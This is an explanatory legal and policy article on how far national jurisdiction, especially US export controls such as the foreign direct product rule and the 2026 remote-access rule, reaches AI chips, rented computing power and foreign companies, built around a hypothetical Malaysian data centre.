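# Export controls and jurisdiction: how far national law reaches AI chips, computing services and models

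## What puts a chip, a data centre or an AI company under a country's law?

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods that an army could also use. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models, with China as the main target. Governments have since taken up limits on who may rent computing power or use a finished model, as well as regulation of the developers themselves.

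Each of these measures is ultimately an order to a person or company, and it is effective only as far as the issuing government can punish the recipient or withhold something the recipient wants. In AI, it is often uncertain whether a government can do either, because the parties to a single computation may be in half a dozen countries.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a company in California designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it. A Singaporean company buys several thousand of these chips, installs them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them out over the internet to a firm whose parent company is headquartered in China. That firm uses the chips to run a model that it sells to customers in Europe. The United States, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, China and the European Union each have some reason to claim jurisdiction over part of this arrangement.

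### Making a rule and making someone obey it

International lawyers separate two powers that everyday talk of "jurisdiction" runs together. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, including some abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, by inspecting, seizing or arresting, for instance. The definitions follow the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the law as it understood it. The Restatement is not itself law, though it may well prove influential outside America, and Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that it keeps the powers apart because different rules govern each. (It also has a category for the work of courts, jurisdiction to adjudicate, which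 matters less here.)

The classic authority for the separation is the *Lotus* case, which arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas near Mytilene, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where on 5 August the Turkish authorities asked the French officer who had been on watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds.

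France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he did on a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it needed only the absence of a rule against it. The Court ruled for Turkey in September 1927, but held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The Court also found that international law leaves a state "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its law, within its own territory, to things that happened elsewhere.

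Turkey could prosecute Lieutenant Demons because he landed in Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had turned round and made for Marseille, Turkey's legal claim over him would have been just as strong, but Turkey could not have acted on it unless France chose to hand him over. This limit was written into the Turkish penal code, whose article on foreigners who commit offences abroad against Turkey or Turks applied only if the offender "is arrested in Turkey".

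The limits on enforcing national law abroad have hardly changed in a century. American investigators who want to pursue a crime in another country still need the acquiescence or consent of that country's authorities, and preferably their help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

### The grounds for making a rule

Lawyers now usually state the test for the power to prescribe more strictly than the Court did in 1927, asking whether the state has a "genuine connection" (the Restatement's phrase) with the thing it wants to regulate. States' reach is still broad. *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a 2024 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, observes that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to extend their laws abroad, though it also recalls the practice's troubling historical ties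 to empire. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for a connection, four of which are relevant to chips. The other two, harm to a state's nationals abroad and crimes of universal concern such as piracy, have little bearing on them.

Territory is the oldest and least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state may make law for the people, property and conduct inside its borders, so Malaysia can regulate the data centre in the example, including its power use and choice of tenants, whoever owns it.

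Nationality allows a state to regulate its own people and companies when they act abroad. For example, the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an anti-bribery law, covers US citizens and residents, as well as businesses that are organised under American law or have their principal place of business in the United States, wherever the bribe is paid. Singapore can regulate its company's conduct in Malaysia on the same ground, and Washington could do so if the data centre's operator were American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility in a survey of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States.

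Nationality is harder to determine for companies, though, because a parent and its foreign subsidiary are separate legal persons. The United States has regularly claimed authority over firms incorporated abroad by arguing that Americans own or control them. International law does not generally accept that argument, as Voetelink (2023) points out in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*.

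A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its own territory. The *Lotus* judgment is an early instance, since the Court treated the Turkish ship as equivalent to Turkish soil and located the effects of the collision there. Most of the modern examples come from competition law. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied the main American antitrust statute to British reinsurance companies accused of conspiring to the harm of American insurers, although Britain already had its own competition rules for them. In the running example this is Europe's ground. A model that runs in Malaysia can mislead or injure a customer in Lyon. (Since the sale itself arguably happens in Europe, plain territory may do much of the work.)

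The remaining ground is protection, under which a state may regulate foreigners abroad for acts directed against its security or a small class of other basic interests. The Restatement's list, reprinted in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, a page from an open legal casebook, includes espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and murdering its officials. Of the four grounds, this is the closest to the declared purpose of export controls. It is probably also the easiest to stretch, because the list of interests is open-ended. Voetelink warns that a state could abuse it by defining its security too broadly.

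Several states can have valid grounds for jurisdiction over the same act, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims. The 1987 Restatement described a state's duty to weigh its own interests against those of other states before regulating. The 2018 version rejected this duty because too little state practice supported it. Ryngaert once hoped the duty would become law but concedes that it has not. In his earlier research, he could find only two decisions supporting it, one German and one American.

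Ryngaert is more critical of "genuine connection", which he thinks the drafters left too vague even for jurisdiction based on territory. His example is a payment in US dollars that clears through an American bank account. The wording leaves open whether this brief passage through the account gives the United States a genuine territorial link to the transaction. Ryngaert has argued elsewhere that it does not. American chip controls often rest on links about as weak.

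The firmer limits tend to come from a state's own law. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. This presumption gives anyone abroad little protection from US export controls. Voetelink reads the export control statutes as plainly meant to apply abroad, since they expressly regulate re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another).

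### Export controls and the item

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs controls on civilian goods with military uses, sets the American controls on AI chips. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR list goods, software and technology in numbered categories. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the category, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence is BIS's permission for a specific transaction, often with conditions.

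An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. People confuse the two often enough that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a warning about it in *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the regulations. For example, a cheap keyboard made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it to most of the world without a licence. Being subject to the EAR means that BIS has the authority to impose a requirement, and later parts of the regulations set out whether it has done so.

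The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes the names from the State Department, whose list prevails if the two differ. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* includes China in D:5, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Venezuela and others, but not Malaysia or Singapore. A rule written for D:5 therefore applies to China without naming it. Macau is outside the group, and the chip rules generally add it by name.

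Some of those rules also contain a headquarters test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore counts as Chinese, just as one in Shanghai does. The test determines which customers sellers may not supply without a licence, and the sellers are usually much easier to punish than the customers. The United States does not claim that the subsidiary owes it obedience as an American company would.

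This body of law is distinctive because its controls attach to the item as well as to the person. *Part 734* covers "All U.S. origin items wherever located". If a Singaporean company buys a controlled chip made in the United States and wants to resell it in a third country, it may need a licence from Washington, even if no American takes part in the resale and the chip does not return to the United States. Arms exporters impose similar controls. In 2023, governments that wanted to give their Leopard tanks to Ukraine first needed authorisation from Germany, where the tanks were built. The EAR apply the same principle to a huge range of civilian goods and, through the foreign direct product rule, to some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. Washington would use that rule to control the chip in the running example, which is made in Taiwan and need never enter the United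 States.

It is unclear which accepted ground of jurisdiction supports a control of this kind. Voetelink argues that the United States cannot claim jurisdiction over a Californian chip abroad on the basis of nationality, as it can over a citizen, because an object has no legal personality and therefore no nationality. He thinks the protective principle is a better basis, since the controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from an adversary. But that principle was made for acts such as spying and forging banknotes, and he calls it "a big step" to extend it to building AI systems with advanced chips. He accepts the American rules in principle but asks the United States to justify them better. His argument concerns foreign-made goods, whose connection to the United States is weakest. The case is presumably easier for a chip exported from the United States.

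The EAR apply to persons as well as items. They cover specific activities of US persons anywhere in the world, mainly work connected with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a named person, American or foreign, from taking part in transactions that involve items under the EAR.

### Who could do what to whom

The table applies all this to the Malaysian data centre. It assumes that the tenant is run from China and that each company keeps its offices, staff and money in its home country, apart from the data centre itself.

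| Company | Governments with a claim, and the ground | What they could in fact do |
|---|---|---|
| Californian chip designer | United States (territory, nationality) | The United States can fine it and prosecute its managers |
| Taiwanese manufacturer | Taiwan (territory, nationality); United States (protection, through the American technology in the chip) | Taiwan can punish it directly; the United States can cut off American equipment, software and customers |
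| Singaporean data-centre company | Malaysia (territory); Singapore (nationality); United States (protection, through the controlled chips) | Malaysia can enter the site and seize the chips; Singapore can punish the company; the United States can refuse it more chips |
| Chinese-owned tenant | China (territory, nationality); Malaysia (computing on its soil); European Union (effects, sales there); United States (protection, through the controlled chips) | China can punish it directly; Malaysia can disconnect it; the European Union can shut it out of the market; the United States can forbid others to supply it |

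The United States has a claim in every row of the table, but only in the top row could it send an officer with a warrant. In the others it can wait, as Turkey in effect did, until a person or some property comes within reach, such as when an executive changes planes in Los Angeles or a payment passes through New York. It can also refuse to supply something, which may be a worse threat than any fine to a manufacturer that cannot run its factory without American equipment. For the tenant, the strength of that threat depends on what it still needs from American suppliers once it has rented its computers.

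Malaysia, by contrast, could have the machines switched off immediately, but nothing in the law described so far obliges it to enforce an American rule, and its own law may allow the arrangement. Richardson and colleagues describe data centres in general in similar terms. Several governments may claim authority over one facility, but whether a claim gives a government control depends on enforcement power, companies' cooperation and existing agreements between states.

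Suppose an American rule forbids the tenant to use these chips. The tenant has no office or bank account in the United States, has paid its rent for the year and wants nothing more from any American supplier. China does not want to punish it, and Malaysia and Singapore see no breach of their own laws. The rule applies to the tenant, on a ground that at least some international lawyers would defend, but no government that could enforce it intends to do so. What can the United States still achieve through the companies it can reach?

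## How does American law follow a chip through foreign hands?

American export controls can apply to an item because it came from the United States, because it contains enough American parts, or because somebody abroad made it with American technology. The chip in the running example is covered for the third reason.

### Re-exports and transfers

The Bureau of Industry and Security controls in-country transfers as well as exports and re-exports. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the item does not move. Goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as going to the final destination.

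Re-exports and in-country transfers together cover the whole life of the example's chip. Its shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a re-export, although nobody exported it from the United States. If the crates stop at Singapore's port on the way, the shipment is still a re-export to Malaysia. If the Singaporean owner later sells the servers to its Chinese-owned tenant, that is an in-country transfer, even if the machines stay in the same racks. BIS can require a licence at each of these steps, even if no American company is a party to the sale.

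### Counting American parts

The *de minimis* rule in the EAR exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content. For most destinations, a product is outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of its value. For a few embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%. A Malaysian scanner worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts is outside the EAR if sold to India but subject to them if sold to Iran.

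For some goods the limit is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China come under the EAR if they contain even one American integrated circuit of a listed kind, unless BIS has exempted the supplying country. The limit is also zero for one class of lithography machine (lithography prints the circuit pattern on the silicon) when the buyer will use it to make advanced chips. This second rule does not apply if the country the machine comes from has its own controls on such machines. Japan introduced controls in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a footnote in the regulations.

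These rules do little to bring a processor made in Taiwan under American law. It may contain no American parts, which leaves almost nothing to count under the percentage test.

### Goods made with American technology

The foreign direct product rule puts a foreign-made item under the EAR if the item is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule applies regardless of how much American content the item contains.

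The rule dates from 1959, and Voetelink describes its early form as a narrow Cold War policy. It applied only if the American technology was sensitive enough to require a written assurance from its foreign recipient about where it would go, and if the foreign product was controlled for national security reasons and bound for one of certain countries. For sixty years the rule drew little notice outside the trade, apart from a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982.

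In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, its register of people and organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sending a listed company items subject to the EAR generally requires a licence. But Huawei designed many of its own chips and had them made in Taiwan, and those chips were not subject to the EAR. In May 2020 BIS therefore wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule, applied to Huawei through a footnote in the Entity List, to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. That August BIS added 38 more affiliates to the list and widened the rule to any transaction in which Huawei took part, as buyer, middleman or user.

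Under the Huawei version, the customer's identity was enough to bring a product under the rule, and the product no longer had to be dangerous in itself. BIS confirmed that even basic off-the-shelf goods could be covered. It then extended the rule to all of Russia and Belarus in early 2022, to advanced computing and supercomputers in China that October, and to Iran in February 2023. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

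The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h) of the EAR, is the version that matters for AI chips. It has one test for how the item was made and another for where it is going.

A chip can meet the production test through the technology and software used or through the factory. The example's chip would probably meet it on technology and software alone, because its designers used controlled American versions of both. It could also meet the test through any "major component" of the factory, which the EAR define as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American inspection machine on the line in Taiwan may therefore be enough. In practice the test excludes almost no high-end chips, since every one in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023),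 a note published for the American Society of International Law.

In January 2025, BIS widened the destination test to cover "any location worldwide". Under the November 2024 text, reproduced in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip came under the rule only if someone knew it was going to one of a set of listed countries or to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. ("Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking.) A chip sold to a Singaporean company for use in Malaysia was outside the earlier rule but is now subject to the EAR as soon as it is made.

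A foreign reseller may not know what tools a factory used, so BIS publishes an optional model certificate for suppliers to sign and pass down the supply chain. The factory carries more of the burden. When a contract chipmaker wants to ship an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless the chipmaker shows otherwise in one of the permitted ways.

### Which chips are powerful enough

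The destination test covers the whole world, so the control depends heavily on a technical definition of the chip. The central category is ECCN 3A090.a (an ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is an entry on the American control list). It relies on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being processed. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length prevents a manufacturer from raising or lowering a chip's score merely by choosing another format. If the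 formats still give different results, the highest counts.

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models when it appeared in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the A100 is just above the threshold. The H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

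A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls within 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets this threshold if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without this second threshold, a buyer could avoid the first by wiring together several small, efficient chips instead of one large one.

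### The headquarters test and a year of doubt

At first, the licence requirement for AI chips depended mainly on the destination country, so a Chinese group could avoid it by having a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur buy the chips there. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 by applying the headquarters test to sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world.

The problem began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send the most powerful chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers and countries. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). With a licence now required for foreign buyers generally, a separate requirement for Chinese-owned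 buyers seemed unnecessary, so BIS moved it from § 744.23 of the EAR into the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6.

The Trump administration then dropped the worldwide requirement. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The regulations did not change, so the headquarters test was now in a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce. Quartz (2026) reported that the practical issue was whether a seller could supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

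On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the press release was itself a "rule" and so could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the finding to have little practical effect because the Office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

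BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The headquarters test still applied, and in BIS's view had applied all along, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise of non-enforcement covered only what that rule had added. This is a sensible reading of the history, but BIS took a year to offer it. A seller who supplied a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia during that year has a decent excuse. It would probably help more against a prosecution, where the government must prove a wilful violation, than against a civil fine.

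The guidance was less strict about chips already in place. "Bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing them "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

The AI Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded most of it in a rule presented chiefly as a measure on remote access (BIS, 2026). The new rule directly affects the running example, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h), restored the older licence requirements by country, and added requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The table shows whether a seller needed a licence for a Taiwan-made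 A100, assuming the buyer was not on the Entity List and the chip was to stay in Malaysia.

| Period | Sale to the Singaporean company | Sale to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No | No |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | Yes on paper, but BIS did not enforce it | Yes, though sellers had reason to doubt it until 31 May 2026 |
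| Since 19 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |

A licence requirement also gives BIS bargaining power. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would refuse applications to send advanced AI chips to China, but it now considers some case by case, including applications for Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, including third-party testing in the United States. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so to qualify, a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in China must first go to the United States, where American jurisdiction is undisputed. It would presumably incur a 25% tariff on arrival, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

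### Why a foreign company obeys

BIS cannot raid a factory in Taiwan, but it can make the factory very hard to run. Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and visits from the supplier's engineers for as long as they operate, and much of this comes from American companies. If BIS put the manufacturer on the Entity List, those companies would need licences to keep supplying it. Many foreign suppliers would need them too, because the listing can trigger the foreign direct product rule. BIS could also issue a denial order, which would be even harsher.

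In its October 2022 controls, BIS barred Americans from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence. Within weeks, many American executives, engineers and scientists at chipmakers there had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

The best evidence that such threats work on a foreign chipmaker is that TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC is Taiwanese, Huawei is Chinese, and Taiwan had not forbidden the trade. Yet TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after BIS announced the new rule in May 2020, and it stopped shipments that September, when the grace period ended. It did so without a fine or a court order, presumably because it could replace Huawei's business but not its American equipment.

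Foreign chipmakers have also asked Washington for permission to keep equipping plants they already own. TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix all had factories in China when the United States introduced its October 2022 controls, and all three obtained one-year licences. The Korean firms later gained a longer-lasting authorisation, but it has expired. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that they are back on annual licences, so their supply of tools for their Chinese plants now depends on a yearly decision in Washington.

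An individual who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act can also be imprisoned for up to twenty years. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

BIS used the civil power against Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives. After the August 2020 rule, Seagate's two competitors, one of them the Japanese company Toshiba, stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate continued. By September 2021 it had shipped more than seven million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Most buyers can get hard drives without a licence, but Seagate made its drives with machines that were themselves products of controlled American technology, so the rule covered its sales to Huawei. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, then the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history. BIS also imposed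 a five-year denial order but suspended it, so Seagate would lose its export privileges only if it broke the terms.

The Seagate case is weaker evidence than it looks that the United States can punish foreigners. The parent company is incorporated in Ireland, and one of the two units that settled is Singaporean, but the other is in California, where Seagate has offices, staff and money. A fine would matter much less to a firm with none of these in the United States. Toshiba's and TSMC's decisions to stop selling are better evidence.

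### Whether the rule exceeds international law

Critics of the foreign direct product rule begin with the weak connection between the United States and the goods. Voetelink, who on balance defends the rule, says it rests on "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable". The rule can cover a product that a foreign company makes abroad with no American parts and sells to another foreigner. Neither territory nor nationality gives the United States jurisdiction over such a sale, which leaves the protective principle as the possible basis.

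The critics accept this ground for a missile guidance chip but not for the Entity List versions, which can cover ordinary consumer goods because of who is buying them. If a laptop were dangerous, they argue, BIS would have put it on the control list for everyone. They also point to a bargain with China. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Two months later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026, after China agreed to hold back its own controls on rare earth metals. The critics argue that a government that really thought the measure vital to its security would not have suspended it in a bargain over minerals.

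The usual reply is that the United States is setting terms for the supply of technology it owns or controls, not giving orders to foreigners. Since it could refuse to supply that technology to anyone, it may supply it on the condition that the buyer not use it to make things for certain customers. A company that dislikes the terms can buy its tools elsewhere.

This reply fits the 1959 rule rather well, because the foreign recipient had given a written assurance and knew what it was agreeing to. It fits § 734.9(h) less well. A factory that bought an American machine in 2015 promised nothing about AI chips for Chinese companies, because no such rule existed then, but BIS now applies the condition to every chip the machine helps to make. The firm that later buys those chips may never have dealt with an American supplier. If it obeys, it does so because it fears what it would otherwise lose,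 not because it has consented.

The advanced computing rule is nevertheless easier to defend than the Huawei rule. It covers only chips above a stated level of performance, and BIS justifies that level by saying such chips can improve weapons design and battlefield decisions. A foreign government might think this military reason exaggerated, but it at least has something to do with the chip. The rule's worldwide scope is harder to justify this way, because it covers sales between friendly countries even when the sales have no known link to China.

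No court is likely to decide the matter soon. China brought a complaint about the October 2022 controls to the World Trade Organization that December. But the United States has for years blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body, which now has no judges, so a losing party can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. The International Court of Justice could hear a case only with American consent. Other governments have mostly kept quiet, which Voetelink warns could easily be taken for acceptance. With the Russia controls, the United States made it easier for them to stay quiet by exempting countries that adopted similar controls.

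### What the reach depends on

Export controls can therefore bind companies that are not under the controlling state's own law. TSMC is not American, but it dropped a major customer when Washington required it to. Like an American company, it could not operate without American suppliers.

The foreign direct product rule gives foreign companies a reason to reduce their dependence on American technology. Toolmakers in the Netherlands and Japan could in principle build machines without it and sell them to China outside the rule. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* concluded that this would make the American controls ineffective, which is why Washington pressed both governments to adopt controls of their own.

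Some customers have a simpler way to avoid depending on American suppliers. The Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia rents time on chips that somebody else owns, so it does not need to buy any.

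## Is renting a computer in another country an export?

Until November 2026, American law treated selling AI chips and renting them out differently. Selling an H100 to a company headquartered in China required a licence from BIS, wherever that company operated. But a Malaysian operator that had acquired its H100s lawfully could rent ten thousand of them to the same company, and in general neither side needed a licence.

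The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing power receives none of these. The customer sends a program and data to the data centre over the internet, the chips run the program, and the results come back the same way. The chips stay in the data centre and still belong to the operator. On this view, the operator has sold a service without exporting anything.

BIS adopted this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or a cloud (a pool of shared machines that customers use over a network) was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and adds that BIS took the same position on software. A company could put a controlled program on an American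 server and let foreigners use it from abroad, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This approach fits AI training badly. A company that rents chips to train a model does so to get the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Although the operator keeps the chips, the company can copy the weights to its home country and run the model on whatever chips it has there.

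Some rentals remained illegal under the opinions. An American cloud company that knowingly helped a Chinese missile programme would have broken the EAR's rules on the activities of US persons, whoever owned the chips. But Chinese firms could still rent computing power for ordinary commercial use, and other companies built businesses on supplying it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would have been illegal even while rental was allowed.

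### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Chinese firms could have remote access to an estimated 670,000 H100-equivalents (a measure that counts chips by their computing power, with one H100 as one), according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The brief says this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. That implies China has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting, and that rented machines would make up a little over a third of the total.

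The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. IAPS took the 670,000 figure from an article in The Substrate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and does not explain how The Substrate arrived at it or where the baseline for the 60% comes from. The brief gives 60% as a minimum for 2026 in its main text, but as "about 60 percent" in its endnote, and only if the reports of 670,000 are right.

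Rented computing power is hard to count because rental contracts are private and operators seldom name their tenants. But the policy problem would be much the same even if the true amount were half the estimate. Renting would still add about 30% to China's computing power, which is a lot to leave outside controls meant to limit it.

### Attempts to control the customer

The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American providers of rented computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

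This proposal depended on the provider's nationality. The Singaporean company in the running example rents out its own machines, so it would have had nothing to verify or report. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal, and President Trump then revoked the executive order that the part on AI training was based on.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a warning instead. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag" to the guidance on when exporters should be suspicious of a transaction. The red flag concerned companies that supply computing services to help certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model with controlled weights. BIS never enforced that rule either.

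A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote conditions on remote users into chip licences. Under its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS considers some sales of the H200 to China. An exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It must also confirm that the order will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

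The conditions on remote access are more demanding. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the applicant must describe how the buyer will keep military and weapons-related users from logging in, and list the remote customers the buyer expects to have in China, Belarus, Cuba and other named countries. Baker McKenzie notes that the exporter's certification covers remote users of the chips as well as recipients. Because the policy applies only to exports from the United States, an exporter that makes a false certification will usually have people or property that American authorities can reach.

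As a result, for ten months an H200 sent to Shanghai under licence came with conditions on who could log in to it, but an H200 already in a Malaysian data centre generally did not, even if the user was the same company in Shanghai.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered addressing the problem more directly by giving BIS clear authority over remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. ABC News reports that he told Congress that controls on physical exports gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them through the cloud. The House passed the bill 369 to 22. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, and neither was law by early December 2026.

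The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require licences for remote access, as it does for shipments. It would not ban Chinese firms from renting chips. IAPS supports the bill, arguing that BIS does not read its current authority as covering cloud services, and cites the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 and another from 2011.

The two versions differ most in the kinds of service they cover. The Senate version covers remote access only through "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents bare machines and runs its own software on them. The bill takes this term from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The House definition is much broader. The table compares both versions with the amendment that IAPS recommends.

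| Type of service | What the customer gets | Senate bill | IAPS's amendment | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Machines on which it runs its own software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Platform as a service | A managed system for building, training or running models | Not covered | Covered | Apparently covered |
| Software as a service | A finished program, such as a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently covered |

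The Senate version would be easy to avoid. A Chinese developer barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider maintains the machines and the developer supplies the data and the design. IAPS would prevent this by adding such platforms to the definition.

The House version, by contrast, could reach too far, giving BIS power over a great deal of ordinary business software and over access to American AI models. IAPS does not think this is reason enough to exclude finished software, but it wants Congress to set clear limits if it does include such software.

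The Senate bill also covers access only by certain parties, namely the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, organisations located or headquartered there, and persons "subject to the jurisdiction" of those countries, with Hong Kong and Macau added by name. The list is shorter than Country Group D:5, which has more than twenty countries, but the phrase about jurisdiction could be very wide. China can claim jurisdiction over its citizens wherever they live, so a literal reading would cover a Chinese engineer who rents a server in Paris.

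### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Trump administration acted without waiting for Congress. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a 132-page rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

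BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has had a chance to comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The headquarters test from the rules on sales applies here too. BIS will judge applications case by case.

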